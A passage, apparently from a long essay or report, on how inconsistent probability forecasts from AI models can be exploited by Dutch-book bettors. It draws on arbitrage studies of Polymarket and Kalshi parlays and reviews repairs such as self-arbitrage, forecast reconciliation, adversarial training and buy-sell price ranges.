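Decision makers can also become too suspicious. In experiments by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present, and suspecting manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. A board that sees answers from 27% to 36% might likewise stop using the forecaster, even on plans where every route gives a risk near 5%.

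## What real prediction markets show

People on a prediction market have to honor the prices they offer, so if the prices of linked questions contradict one another, a bettor can take real money from whoever offered them. Researchers can measure how often this happens.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket sells a YES ticket and a NO ticket on each question, and the correct one pays $1. It settles trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each account bought and at what price. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) used these records to study 17,218 questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that includes the US presidential election. About half of the questions stood alone. The others came in groups in which exactly one answer could be "yes", such as a list of candidates for the same office.

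They estimate that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices:

| Trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on a single question | $10.6 million |
| Buying YES across a group | $11.1 million |
| Buying NO across a group | $17.3 million |
| Selling YES or NO across a group | $0.6 million |
| Combining two separate markets | $0.1 million |

The most profitable strategy was buying NO tickets across a group of outcomes of which only one can happen. If the NO tickets on three candidates cost $0.55, $0.62 and $0.75, a bettor pays $1.92 for all three. At least two of the candidates must lose, so the tickets pay at least $2.

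The most profitable account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 per transaction, and the top ten accounts together made about a fifth of the total profit. Some of the biggest winners traded so often that they look like bots. One trader bought both YES and NO on the same question for under 2 cents apiece and made $58,983 from that trade.

Trades that combined separate markets earned very little. For example, suppose one market covers which party wins a state and another covers the winning margin. A bettor can buy a Democratic win in the first and every possible Republican margin in the second. Exactly one of these tickets will pay $1, so the bettor profits if they cost less than $1 in total.

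Saguillo and colleagues looked for pairs like this by having a DeepSeek language model work out which outcomes could occur together. Of 46,360 pairs of political markets that ended on election day, the model marked 1,576 as linked. An automatic check cut these to 374, and the researchers then rejected all but 13 by hand, so a bettor who trusted the model would have traded mostly on false pairs. Many of the rejected pairs had only a loose connection, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others, the model had confused two different results, such as the popular vote and the electoral college.

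Traders had profited from five of the 13 genuine pairs, and the four profits listed add up to about $95,000. The total for all of Polymarket is probably higher, because the search covered only markets with the same topic and end date. It also left out pairs in which one event implies another but not the reverse.

*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) looks at a one-way relation of this kind. A basketball team that wins by at least two points also wins, so a ticket on the larger margin should never cost more than a ticket on the win. When it does, a bettor can buy YES on the win and NO on the larger margin. At least one of them pays, and both pay if the team wins by exactly one point. In 8.59 million observations of the two prices, the study found only 290 chances to make this trade at a profit, mostly in the last minutes of a game. The median return was about 1%, and bettors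 could trade only small amounts at those prices.

### A much lower estimate

The $40 million figure depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied a stricter definition to the same 12 months and found $291,424 for groups of outcomes, about 1% of the $29 million in the earlier study.

Saguillo and colleagues treat an account's purchases within about an hour as parts of one trade and let the trader leave out unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues count a trade only if the account bought a complete set within ten minutes, or bought tickets and converted them through a Polymarket feature within about ten seconds.

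The looser definition includes trades that weren't Dutch books. Say a trader buys YES for $0.40, the price rises, and half an hour later the trader buys NO for $0.40. The pair cost $0.80 and will pay $1, but for half an hour the trader was betting on the event and could have lost. Similarly, a trader who leaves out an outcome with a 2% chance will lose heavily about one time in 50.

The $10.6 million from single questions looks doubtful for the same reason. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, so the two prices can't easily become inconsistent. Gebele and colleagues rebuilt both sides of the market from 308 million messages sent during one week in May 2026 and found 20 mismatches, which they attributed to errors in the data feed. If the market worked the same way in 2024, most traders who bought both YES and NO for a total of less than $1 must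 have bought them at different times.

The stricter definition can exclude genuine arbitrage too, such as a complete set that took 15 minutes to assemble. The true figure is probably in between, and I expect it is nearer the lower one. Gebele and colleagues estimate a profit of $1.12 million for all events listed up to the end of 2025. Their estimate leaves out 75 suspicious conversions in which three accounts made $381,748 in seven minutes, possibly by arranging to transfer money among themselves.

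### Why some gaps stay open

Traders made 97% of the $1.12 million by using Polymarket's conversion feature, which turns some sets of NO tickets into cash and YES tickets before anyone knows the result. In a race between A, B and C, a NO ticket on A and a NO ticket on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same as $1 in cash plus a YES ticket on C, and Polymarket will exchange one for the other. A bettor who buys the two NO tickets for $1.15 can convert them, sell the YES ticket on C for $0.18, and make $0.03 within seconds.

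Polymarket offers no conversion in the opposite direction. If YES tickets on all three candidates cost $0.97 together, the bettor has to buy them and wait for the election. If the election is a year away, the return is about 3%, which the bettor might get from a bank with less trouble.

The prices fit this explanation. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 gaps that traders couldn't close by conversion and only 36 that they could. Of 624 gaps whose durations they analyzed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, while the rest typically closed in about 16 seconds. Gaps may stay open for an hour because nobody wants to lock up money to close them. Competition also seems to have reduced the median profit from a conversion, which fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents in early 2026.

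Arbitrage on an exchange has other risks and costs. A bettor who needs three tickets may buy two and then find that the price of the third has changed. Fees matter more for books with many tickets, because a fee of 1 cent per ticket takes 5 cents from a book of five. Polymarket charged no trading fee during the period Saguillo and colleagues studied, but Kalshi, a large US exchange, adds fees to the price of each trade.

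The exchange may also settle a question in an unexpected way. On Polymarket, anyone can challenge a proposed result, and holders of a separate cryptocurrency then vote on it. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, but the rules of the market on it allowed only one "yes". A book within that market would still have paid, because exactly one ticket won, but one that combined it with a market on another site could have lost on both sides.

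A limit on how many tickets each customer can hold caps a bettor's profit from any one gap between prices but doesn't make the prices more consistent. Such a limit gives an AI forecaster little protection if the bettor can keep asking new questions.

An AI forecaster that traded at its stated probabilities would in some ways be easier to exploit than an exchange. It would sell the bettor every ticket in the book at the quoted price, so no price would move before the bettor finished buying. The bettor would still have to wait for the events to resolve, unless the forecaster also bought tickets back at consistent prices.

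### Parlays

Polymarket decides which questions to list, but a parlay lets the customer choose a combination of events and bet that all of them will happen. Parlays are probably the closest thing on a real exchange to an adversary who picks the question.

Parlays accounted for about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in trading volume in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Two other reports are consistent with this but don't confirm it directly. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that parlays made up 61% of the volume on one September weekend. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) puts parlays and other sports contracts together at about 85% of volume in the 30 days before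 November 20, but doesn't separate the two.

The amounts at risk are much smaller than these volumes, because Chernikova's figures count each ticket at its face value of $1, whatever the customer paid for it. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reports a day when long-shot parlays made up 38% of $3.01 billion in volume. Customers staked only $4.1 million on them, or about a third of a cent per dollar of parlay volume.

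EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) estimates that customers had bet a total of about $7.1 billion on Kalshi parlays since September 2025. The estimated fees and losses together come to about 14 cents per dollar bet.

### Who prices a parlay

Kalshi doesn't keep a standing price for every possible combination. A customer requests a quote, and professional trading firms reply with prices. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on pricing parlays, cites a Sportico report that these firms are outside institutions. They have an advantage over an AI forecaster that answers every question because they see the whole combination before naming a price, can charge a wide margin, and can decline to quote.

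The margins on parlays are wide. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) found in *ParlayMarket* that the average gap between buying and selling prices was about 12 cents for parlays, compared with 5 cents for single events with similar amounts outstanding. For two-event parlays, the gap was about 24 cents even after combining the best quotes from different firms.

They also requested prices for 33 parlays that each combined an NBA game with a tennis match. Such events should be almost independent, so a fair price is roughly the product of the two separate prices. All 33 quotes were higher than that. In 13 cases, the parlay cost more than the cheaper of its two events, which no probability distribution allows.

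The customer still couldn't make a Dutch book from these quotes. Say the two events cost $0.60 and $0.50, and a firm offers to sell the parlay for $0.52. The customer would have to sell the parlay at that price and buy the $0.50 ticket. But with a gap of 24 cents between its buying and selling prices, the firm would pay only $0.28 for the parlay. The absurd selling price can hurt only a customer who accepts it.

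Prices that customers accepted were less extreme. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 12,639 Kalshi parlays on separate games. With two to four events, the median price was almost exactly the product of the individual events' prices. The markup over that product was about 1% with five events and 22% with ten. Perhaps customers turn down the worst quotes, which would explain why Rana and colleagues found high prices for two events and Moshrefi didn't.

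Yet the parlays in Moshrefi's sample that cost 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. The markup can't easily explain this if the separate prices were accurate, as Moshrefi argues, and most parlays combined only a few events. Luck may have played a part, since the sample covers 15 days and one upset can make many parlays lose at once.

Selling parlays can be profitable. Rana and colleagues replayed 5,436 parlay trades on NBA games from March 7, 2026. The sellers won 84.5% of these bets and made about $244,000 at the actual prices. In August, Kalshi began charging the firms that quote parlay prices, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*.

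A seller who multiplied the separate prices would underprice parlays on events that tend to happen together. If two events each have a 50% chance and nearly always coincide, this seller would offer the parlay for $0.25 when it's worth almost $0.50. The prices are coherent, because they fit a distribution in which the events are independent. But anyone who knows the events are connected can profit on average, and can keep doing so if the seller never learns from the trades.

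### Losses across many markets

An automated market maker can't decline to quote. The standard design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule, which raises the price as traders buy. If the market maker has sold q more YES tickets than NO tickets on a question, its price for YES is

p = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b)),

where b is a liquidity setting. A larger b means that each purchase moves the price less.

With b at $100 and an opening price of 50 cents, a trader who buys 500 YES tickets pays $431.36 and pushes the price above 99 cents. If the event happens, the trader collects $500, so the market maker loses $68.64. Further purchases hardly add to the loss, because each new ticket costs nearly $1. The market maker can lose at most $100 × ln 2, or $69.31.

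That limit applies to each market separately, so a market maker that opens 1,000 markets on the same terms can lose 1,000 times as much, or about $69,000, even if the markets are all about the same event. If an AI forecaster opened a new market for every wording of a question, a trader who knew that a merger would close could ask about it in 1,000 ways and win nearly $69 each time.

A bettor who knows nothing about the merger can use cross-wording books instead. With opening prices of 0.7 and 0.4, each book makes about $9.50 at this liquidity setting, so 1,000 of them make about $9,500. The rule limits the loss on each market, but the forecaster also needs a limit on how many markets a bettor can open.

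### Pricing linked events together

A market maker can also use Hanson's rule to run a single market covering every combination of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations. If all of them start at the same price, the market maker can lose at most $100 × ln 1,024, or $693, however many different parlays traders buy.

Separate markets on the same parlays are far riskier for the market maker. Ten events allow 1,023 tickets, counting the single events and every parlay of two or more. Suppose each market opens at the price that would be fair if the events were independent coin tosses. If all ten events happen, and traders have bought every ticket until its price is close to $1, the market maker loses about $355,000. Most of this loss comes from parlays on several events, which start out very cheap.

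A single market also keeps prices coherent, because buying one parlay automatically changes the price of every related ticket. But these prices can be hard to compute. As in the earlier example of 40 coin tosses, pricing a complicated ticket exactly can require counting all the outcomes in which it pays, which is at least as hard as satisfiability.

It takes less computation to keep separate markets and remove some of the arbitrage between them. The market maker searches its own prices for Dutch books and makes the winning trades itself before anyone else can. If A costs 0.7, B costs 0.6 and "A and B" costs 0.2, it raises the price of "A and B" and lowers the other two until no guaranteed profit remains. In 2016, Christian Kroer and colleagues proposed a market maker that does a version of this using integer programming, which can often search a huge set of outcomes without listing them all.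 If the market maker has to stop before it finds every inconsistency, a bettor with more computing time may find the rest.

Rana and colleagues instead simplify the probability distribution. Their market maker stores one number for each event and one for each pair of events, or 820 numbers for 40 events. It computes all its prices from the resulting distribution, which it updates after each trade, so the prices can come to reflect which events tend to happen together. They prove, under their assumptions about how traders behave, that the market maker's expected loss grows no faster than the square of the number of events.

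The saving reduces accuracy somewhat, because the market maker ignores any pattern among three or more events that doesn't follow from the pairs. In the NBA replay, it also had to approximate its calculations, so its prices may not have been exactly coherent. Working as a parlay seller, it accepted 3,973 of the 5,436 trades and made about $114,000, less than half of what the real sellers made, though its profits were steadier relative to their size. The replay used trades that customers had already made at Kalshi's prices, so nobody was trying to exploit the market maker's prices.

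### Have language models lost money this way?

None of these studies shows a language model losing money to a Dutch book. The Polymarket records identify accounts only by blockchain address, so a model could have made some of the losing trades. The profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated were hypothetical, and benchmark scores on market questions don't measure whether a model's answers are consistent.

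Arbitrage can arise on an exchange even when every trader is coherent. One person may sell a ticket that pays $1 on a Democratic win for $0.45 because they expect a Republican win, while another sells the equivalent Republican ticket for $0.50 because they expect the opposite. A bettor who buys both makes $0.05 whichever party wins. One of the sellers will also make money, but an AI forecaster that sold both tickets at those prices would lose $0.05 either way.

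Traders much more often lose to others who know more, which can happen even when prices are consistent. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Avoid Prediction Markets* cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in which fewer than 2,000 of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts made 67% of the profits. Kalshi told the newspaper that it had 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one in a recent month. According to the economist Eric Zitzewitz, whom Chernikova quotes, some institutions make money from small traders' habits, such as paying too much for long shots.

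Some apparent chances to profit on average may not be real, however. Moshrefi found that tickets on National Hockey League teams almost never won if they traded at 10 to 40 cents in the last ten minutes before a market closed. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions were overpaying to get out of them. But the ten minutes are counted back from the actual end of the game. If a trailing team scores a late equalizer, the game goes to overtime, and trades from just before the goal may fall outside the last ten minutes. The sample therefore leaves out many comebacks, and a bettor who sold these tickets during a game would do worse than one who sold only those in the sample.

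Professional investors are also using AI with these markets. The hedge fund firm AQR told Chernikova it was exploring whether its models were suited to trading on them directly. The asset manager Franklin Templeton doesn't trade on them, but it uses an AI agent to feed their prices into its investment views. Kiplinger attributes much of the winning traders' advantage to AI but doesn't measure the effect.

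How much a model loses to better-informed traders depends on whether it trades at the market's prices or its own. Suppose a model gives an event 40%, the market price is 55 cents, and the market is right. If the model buys NO tickets on the exchange for 45 cents, it breaks even on average before fees. If it offers to sell YES tickets at its own price of 40 cents, it loses an average of 15 cents on each one. Such losses are a serious risk for current forecasters, since Dominus found that most of those on ForecastBench had done worse than the market price.

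## Repairs and whether they hold on new questions

A developer can try to make a forecaster's answers consistent before anyone trades or acts on them. Several such repairs work well on the kinds of questions their designers chose. But a bettor can ask other kinds, so a repair has to work on relations between questions, and on wordings, that its designers didn't plan for.

### A forecaster that bets against itself

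Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a system that looks for a Dutch book in its own answers and removes it. Given a question, it writes a linked one, such as the negation, and gets a probability for each from an ordinary language model. It treats these probabilities as prices, moves them to where a bettor's trades would push them, and returns the new probability for the original question. If the model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the system answers about 0.45.

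Averaging a model's answers to a question and a rewording of it doesn't guarantee consistency, because the system pairs each question with a different rewording. Suppose the model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of that. For the original question, the system averages 0.5 and 0.6 and answers about 0.55. For the first rewording, it averages 0.6 and 0.7 and answers about 0.65. The two answers still differ by about 0.1, so a bettor can still buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one.

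Running the procedure again on its own output can help, because each round averages over one more rewording and neighboring questions come to share most of their inputs. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, the guaranteed profit on that check shrinks to zero. But the proof only covers linked questions that the system would write itself, and a bettor can word them differently.

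More rounds also get expensive. One round covering all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, so four rounds would take 49⁴, or nearly six million. That would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. For conditional questions, later rounds would also need expressions such as "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in standard probability theory.

Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few versions, each with four rounds of adjustment. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's answers to news questions failed each check, with the repaired relation at the top of each column.

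| Check | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Average profit, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
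| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved results on the check it targeted. But the negation repair more than tripled failures on the "and" check, and a bettor who could use all ten checks would have made about 50% more after the repair. The forecasts also became less accurate.

A repair can create a Dutch book where there was none. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to A, 0.7 to "not A", and 0.2 to "A and B". These answers are coherent, but the model also gives 0.5 to "not both A and B", which is too low. The negation repair leaves A at 0.3 but raises "A and B" from 0.2 to about 0.33. "A and B" now costs more than A, so a bettor can sell the forecaster "A and B", buy A, and keep at least 3 cents. The results don't show whether this happened to GPT-4o-mini.

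The expected-evidence repair did best on new questions. It compares a forecast with the forecasts conditional on some other event happening or not happening, and uses a new event in each round. It only cut failures on its own check from 27% to 20%, but it nearly halved the average profit over all ten checks, perhaps because it adds several extra estimates of the same event. Negation failures became more common, though they were smaller on average. Paleka and colleagues had expected this repair to help generally, but they don't consider the evidence clear. They report no reliable gain from the system on other checks or on accuracy.

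### Reconciling a cluster of forecasts

A system from Yuan and colleagues improves accuracy. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes about six linked ones. These can include the opposite of the original question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a nested series such as winning by at least 1%, 5% and 10%. GPT-5.1 searches for news and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the forecasts and reasons for the whole group and revises each probability.

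Yuan and colleagues trained this smaller model on past ForecastBench questions. They penalized it for inaccurate or inconsistent forecasts and for moving far from GPT-5.1's original probabilities. On 1,587 newer questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

Most of those measures are squared errors, which makes the improvement look larger than it is for a bettor at fixed prices. The root-mean-square gap between 1 and the summed probabilities of an event and its complement fell from about 22 percentage points to about 7. That is a drop of two thirds, compared with 89% for the squared error, and it still leaves a bettor a worthwhile profit of about 7 cents per pair of tickets.

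The comparison with other methods shows where the gains come from:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, complements and alternatives | Change in violations, nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the forecaster's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
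| Simple average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Taking away the forecaster's reasons removed most of the gain in accuracy but hardly affected consistency. Taking away the linked questions did roughly the opposite, and the small loss in accuracy could easily be chance. So the model seems to become more accurate by rereading the evidence and more consistent by seeing the linked questions. The simple average of ten runs wasn't significantly less accurate than the full method.

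Averaging should reduce any inconsistency that comes from random variation, whatever the relation between the questions. If all the inconsistency were random, averaging ten independent runs would cut squared errors by 90%. The actual cut was 76% for complements but only 21% for sets of alternatives, so most of the inconsistency among alternatives was stable, as it was in the stock experiment by Andrews and Sarkar.

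### Why exact consistency doesn't buy accuracy

Projection replaces a set of answers with the nearest coherent set, which can make a correct answer wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answers are 45% and 45%. If the right numbers were 50% and 40%, projection improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, projection changes the first forecast from a correct 40% to an incorrect 45%.

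Even in the second case, projection reduces the total squared distance from the right numbers, from 0.04 to 0.025. Dragonevskiy restates a theorem that projection improves the set's combined Brier score whatever happens. Every possible outcome is a coherent set of answers, and the coherent sets form a region without dents, so moving from outside the region to its nearest point brings the forecaster closer to every outcome. But the theorem covers only the total, so a customer who asked one question may get a worse answer while the answer to another question improves.

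In Dragonevskiy's own test on a small Qwen model, projection raised accuracy on claims and their negations from 53% to 61%, but lowered accuracy on reworded versions of the same claim from 50% to 47%.

A simpler repair is to scale the answers down until they add up to 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, apply a version of this to factual claims. In their example, a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to 1990. They prompt the model to write rival claims and give its confidence in each, then divide its confidence in the original claim by the total for all the claims. With just these two years, each would get 50%. The full method also accounts for how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and it was better calibrated than the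 alternatives they tested.

How well this repair protects against a bettor depends on which rival answers the model generates. Suppose the model gives 60% to each of 1980, 1985 and 1990, but lists 1985 as a rival only when asked about 1985. The repair then scales 1980 and 1990 to 50% each, and 1985 to 33%. A bettor who sells the model a $1 ticket on each year at those prices collects $1.33 and pays out at most $1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also never scale confidence up, so a bettor can still profit by buying every alternative when their prices add up to less than $1.

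### New events but familiar relations

Yuan and colleagues tested the repair on events that the model hadn't seen, which gives stronger evidence than an improvement on the training questions would. The repair helped more on the complements that Claude had written than on the original questions. GPT-5.1 had been less accurate on the complements, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals, although each pair concerned the same event. The repair lowered the score on the complements to 0.141.

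But the test used the same three relations the model had trained on. They don't include conjunctions or conditional questions, and Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Consistency on simple relations may not carry over to conjunctions and conditional questions. Potash's models passed simple checks almost everywhere without any repair, but still gave inconsistent answers about events that depended on a hidden cause.

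Someone also has to supply the links between questions. In the tests, Claude wrote them, a language model then rejected faulty ones, and the researchers found no errors in 150 groups that they checked by hand. They checked only 50 groups of each kind, so up to about 6% of any kind could still be faulty. That error rate may be acceptable for improving average accuracy, but if a system forces two different questions to have the same price, anyone who notices the difference can trade with it at a favorable price.

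Yuan and colleagues measured consistency among questions that the model had revised with the whole cluster in view. A bettor would ask about an event in one session and its complement in another, and the system would presumably write a new cluster each time. That could bring back the problem in the 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 example. Testing this would only require giving each linked question its own cluster and comparing the results.

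### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tried to build consistency into the model itself by adding a training penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from two of its answers. The penalty is |a + b − 1|/2 for answers a and b to a claim and its negation, and |a − c|/2 for answers a and c to the same claim in two formats. Dragonevskiy also trained a control model on the same facts without the penalty.

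In the first experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median profit on negations fell from 0.331 in the control to 0.003. But two of the four training runs had collapsed, and the models answered reasoning questions no better than chance. Some collapsed models answer 0.5 to every question, which incurs none of these penalties. Others give extreme answers that are consistent with one another but only weakly related to the truth.

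The next experiment added a calibration term, which penalizes the model for inaccurate answers to claims whose truth is known. The median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in the control, a 193-fold reduction. Accuracy on facts was slightly higher than in the control, and eight of the ten runs stayed stable.

The calibration term alone cut the profit on negations by a factor of 2.4, and adding the bettor cut it by a further factor of about 80. The calibration term did not reduce the profit from gaps between the Russian and English formats. The bettor did, but much less than on negations, from 0.116 to 0.041. At a profit of 0.041, answers to the same claim in the two formats still differed by about 8 percentage points on average, even though the model had trained on both.

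The 193-fold figure also describes the median pair, but a bettor who can find the pairs that remain exploitable can still profit from them. When Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment on Phi-3.5, a small model from another family, the median yield fell practically to zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Since no pair can yield more than 0.5, at least 15% of the pairs must still have been exploitable.

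### How far the training carries over

Dragonevskiy checked whether Phi-3.5 had merely learned the phrase used for negation in training, which was Russian for "it is not the case that". The new test used a phrase meaning "it is false that" instead. The median profit rose from almost nothing to 0.0052, still far below the control's 0.126. Most of the protection therefore carried over to this wording, but the test covered only one new phrase in otherwise familiar sentences.

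Protection against larger books was mixed. The Qwen model, trained only against pairs, became more consistent on chains of comparisons, where the average profit fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015. In the first experiment, however, the trained model was no more consistent on conjunctions than the original. Both kinds of book combine three claims, so their size doesn't explain the difference. Dragonevskiy suggests that the benefit depends on the words the model trained on, such as "longer", rather than on the logical pattern.

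Results on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, were also mixed. The bettor's profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but its profit between formats only halved. One of the four runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Changing the weight on either the bettor or the calibration term prevented collapse in four further runs. This suggests the original settings were wrong for the larger model, but four runs are too few to show how reliable the fix is.

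A repaired model may also lose its consistency when developers train it on something else. In the control, training on facts alone raised the average profit on chains from 0.0036 to 0.020. But *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 paper by Chandak and colleagues in which another kind of accuracy training, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts, made it more consistent on the ten checks without training it on consistency. A developer would have to test again after each update.

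A fixed list of relations leaves gaps, so Paleka and colleagues propose training the forecaster against an adversary that writes new checks the forecaster is likely to fail. *Revealed Rationality* proposes something similar, with several wordings of each problem. Dragonevskiy's learned trader is a first step, but the method is untested on ordinary free text. The Go programs described earlier are a reason for caution, because retrained adversaries kept beating defenses that had stopped the previous attack.

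### Keeping a record across sessions

An operator can also control the quoted prices without changing the model. Models are much more consistent when they see all the related questions together, and a shared record of past answers would extend that consistency to questions from different customers and sessions.

Before answering a new question, the operator would run two linear programs to find the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with every answer on record. If the model's answer is outside this range, the operator quotes the nearest end. For example, if the recorded probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, the probability of "A and B" must be between 0.3 and 0.6. If the model answers 0.2, the operator quotes 0.3. Every new quote keeps the record coherent, so no Dutch book is possible among the recorded prices.

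Checking new answers against a record of earlier ones works for any relation that the operator has entered correctly, including ones the model wasn't trained on. But the answers then depend on the order of the questions. If the model first gives "A and B" a probability of 0.2 and then gives A 0.7, it can't give B more than 0.5, even though it would otherwise have given B 0.6.

A manager could use this to steer the product launch in the earlier example. If the manager first asks directly about a recall, the forecaster's answer of 27% goes on record. If the forecaster then gives a 40% chance that a supplier changes a component and a 60% chance of a recall in that case, it has to give a 5% chance of a recall without a change to stay consistent, although the model would otherwise have said 20%. An opponent who asks about the supplier and the two conditional chances first gets 36% for the direct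 question. The record removes the contradiction, but whoever asks first can still change the forecast by choosing the order of the questions.

A bettor can also let errors accumulate on the last question and choose which question that is. The forecaster that gives each of 20 candidates a probability of 0.052 has only 0.012 left for the last one after 19 answers. If all the candidates are equally likely to win, the bettor can buy a ticket worth 5 cents for 1.2 cents, which is a very good bet but not a sure profit.

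The operator also has to recognize which questions are linked. If the record lists two wordings of the same question as unrelated, a bettor can trade one against the other. If it lists "100 deaths" and "100 casualties" as the same question, at least one of the prices will probably be wrong. With many linked events, the linear programs run into the computational limits described earlier. When news arrives, the operator has to update all the linked prices together, or a bettor can trade new prices against old ones. No published study appears to have tested a shared record against an adversary.

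### A buying price and a selling price

The last defense is to quote two prices, as most dealers do. The forecaster buys tickets at some margin below its stated probability and sells them at the same margin above it.

Dragonevskiy restates a general 1991 result by the statistician Peter Walley, that price ranges rule out a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities lies within them, each probability inside its own question's range. If every question has the same margin, the smallest margin that rules out a sure loss equals the arbitrage profit, as in the earlier calculation.

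Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to both an event and its negation. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, so it needs a margin of 0.10 to avoid a sure loss. With that margin, it buys tickets at $0.50 and sells them at $0.70, where each ticket pays $1 if its outcome occurs. A bettor who sells it a ticket on each outcome collects $1 and pays out $1. With a margin of 0.08, the forecaster would pay $0.52 for each ticket, and the bettor would keep $0.04.

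The margin has to be large enough for the worst set of questions a bettor can find. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 990 sum to 1 and ten sum to 1.2. The average arbitrage profit is 0.001, but each bad pair needs a margin of 0.10. If the operator sets the margin at the average, a bettor who trades only on the bad pairs still makes $0.198 on each, down from $0.20. If the operator sets it at 0.10, the bettor makes nothing, but the forecasts in the 990 good pairs also get ranges 20 percentage points wide.

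For a model like Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which was sometimes nearly certain of both a claim and its negation, a safe margin could be close to 0.50. A forecast of 50% would then become a range from 0 to 100%. Repairs allow narrower ranges. After the repair by Yuan and colleagues, the typical gap of 7 points between complements would need a margin of about 3.6 points instead of 11. But this margin is based on the typical gap, not the worst case. An operator can't find the worst case by sampling, and calculating it for every possible combination of questions may be infeasible.

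The margin can differ between questions, since Walley's result only requires that a coherent set of probabilities fit inside all the ranges. An operator could ask the model about a recall directly and in parts, get 27% and 36%, and quote those as the two prices. That would also help against steering, because a board with a 30% limit would see that the range includes the limit, instead of seeing only the number the manager preferred.

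Wider ranges on inconsistent questions may also reduce losses to better-informed traders, because Potash's models tended to be less accurate where their direct and indirect forecasts disagreed more (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). An operator can measure this disagreement before the outcome is known, then widen the range or decline to trade.

Dragonevskiy proposes training models to give such ranges themselves, with rewards for narrow ranges and simulated bettors who punish ranges narrower than the evidence justifies. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the width would come to match the model's real uncertainty, but hasn't yet run the experiment.

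A forecaster can lose money even when it quotes a range of prices that rules out every Dutch book. In the earlier example of the two primes, the forecaster might buy tickets at 15 cents and sell them at 35, but the bettor who multiplied the primes already knows whether to buy or sell.
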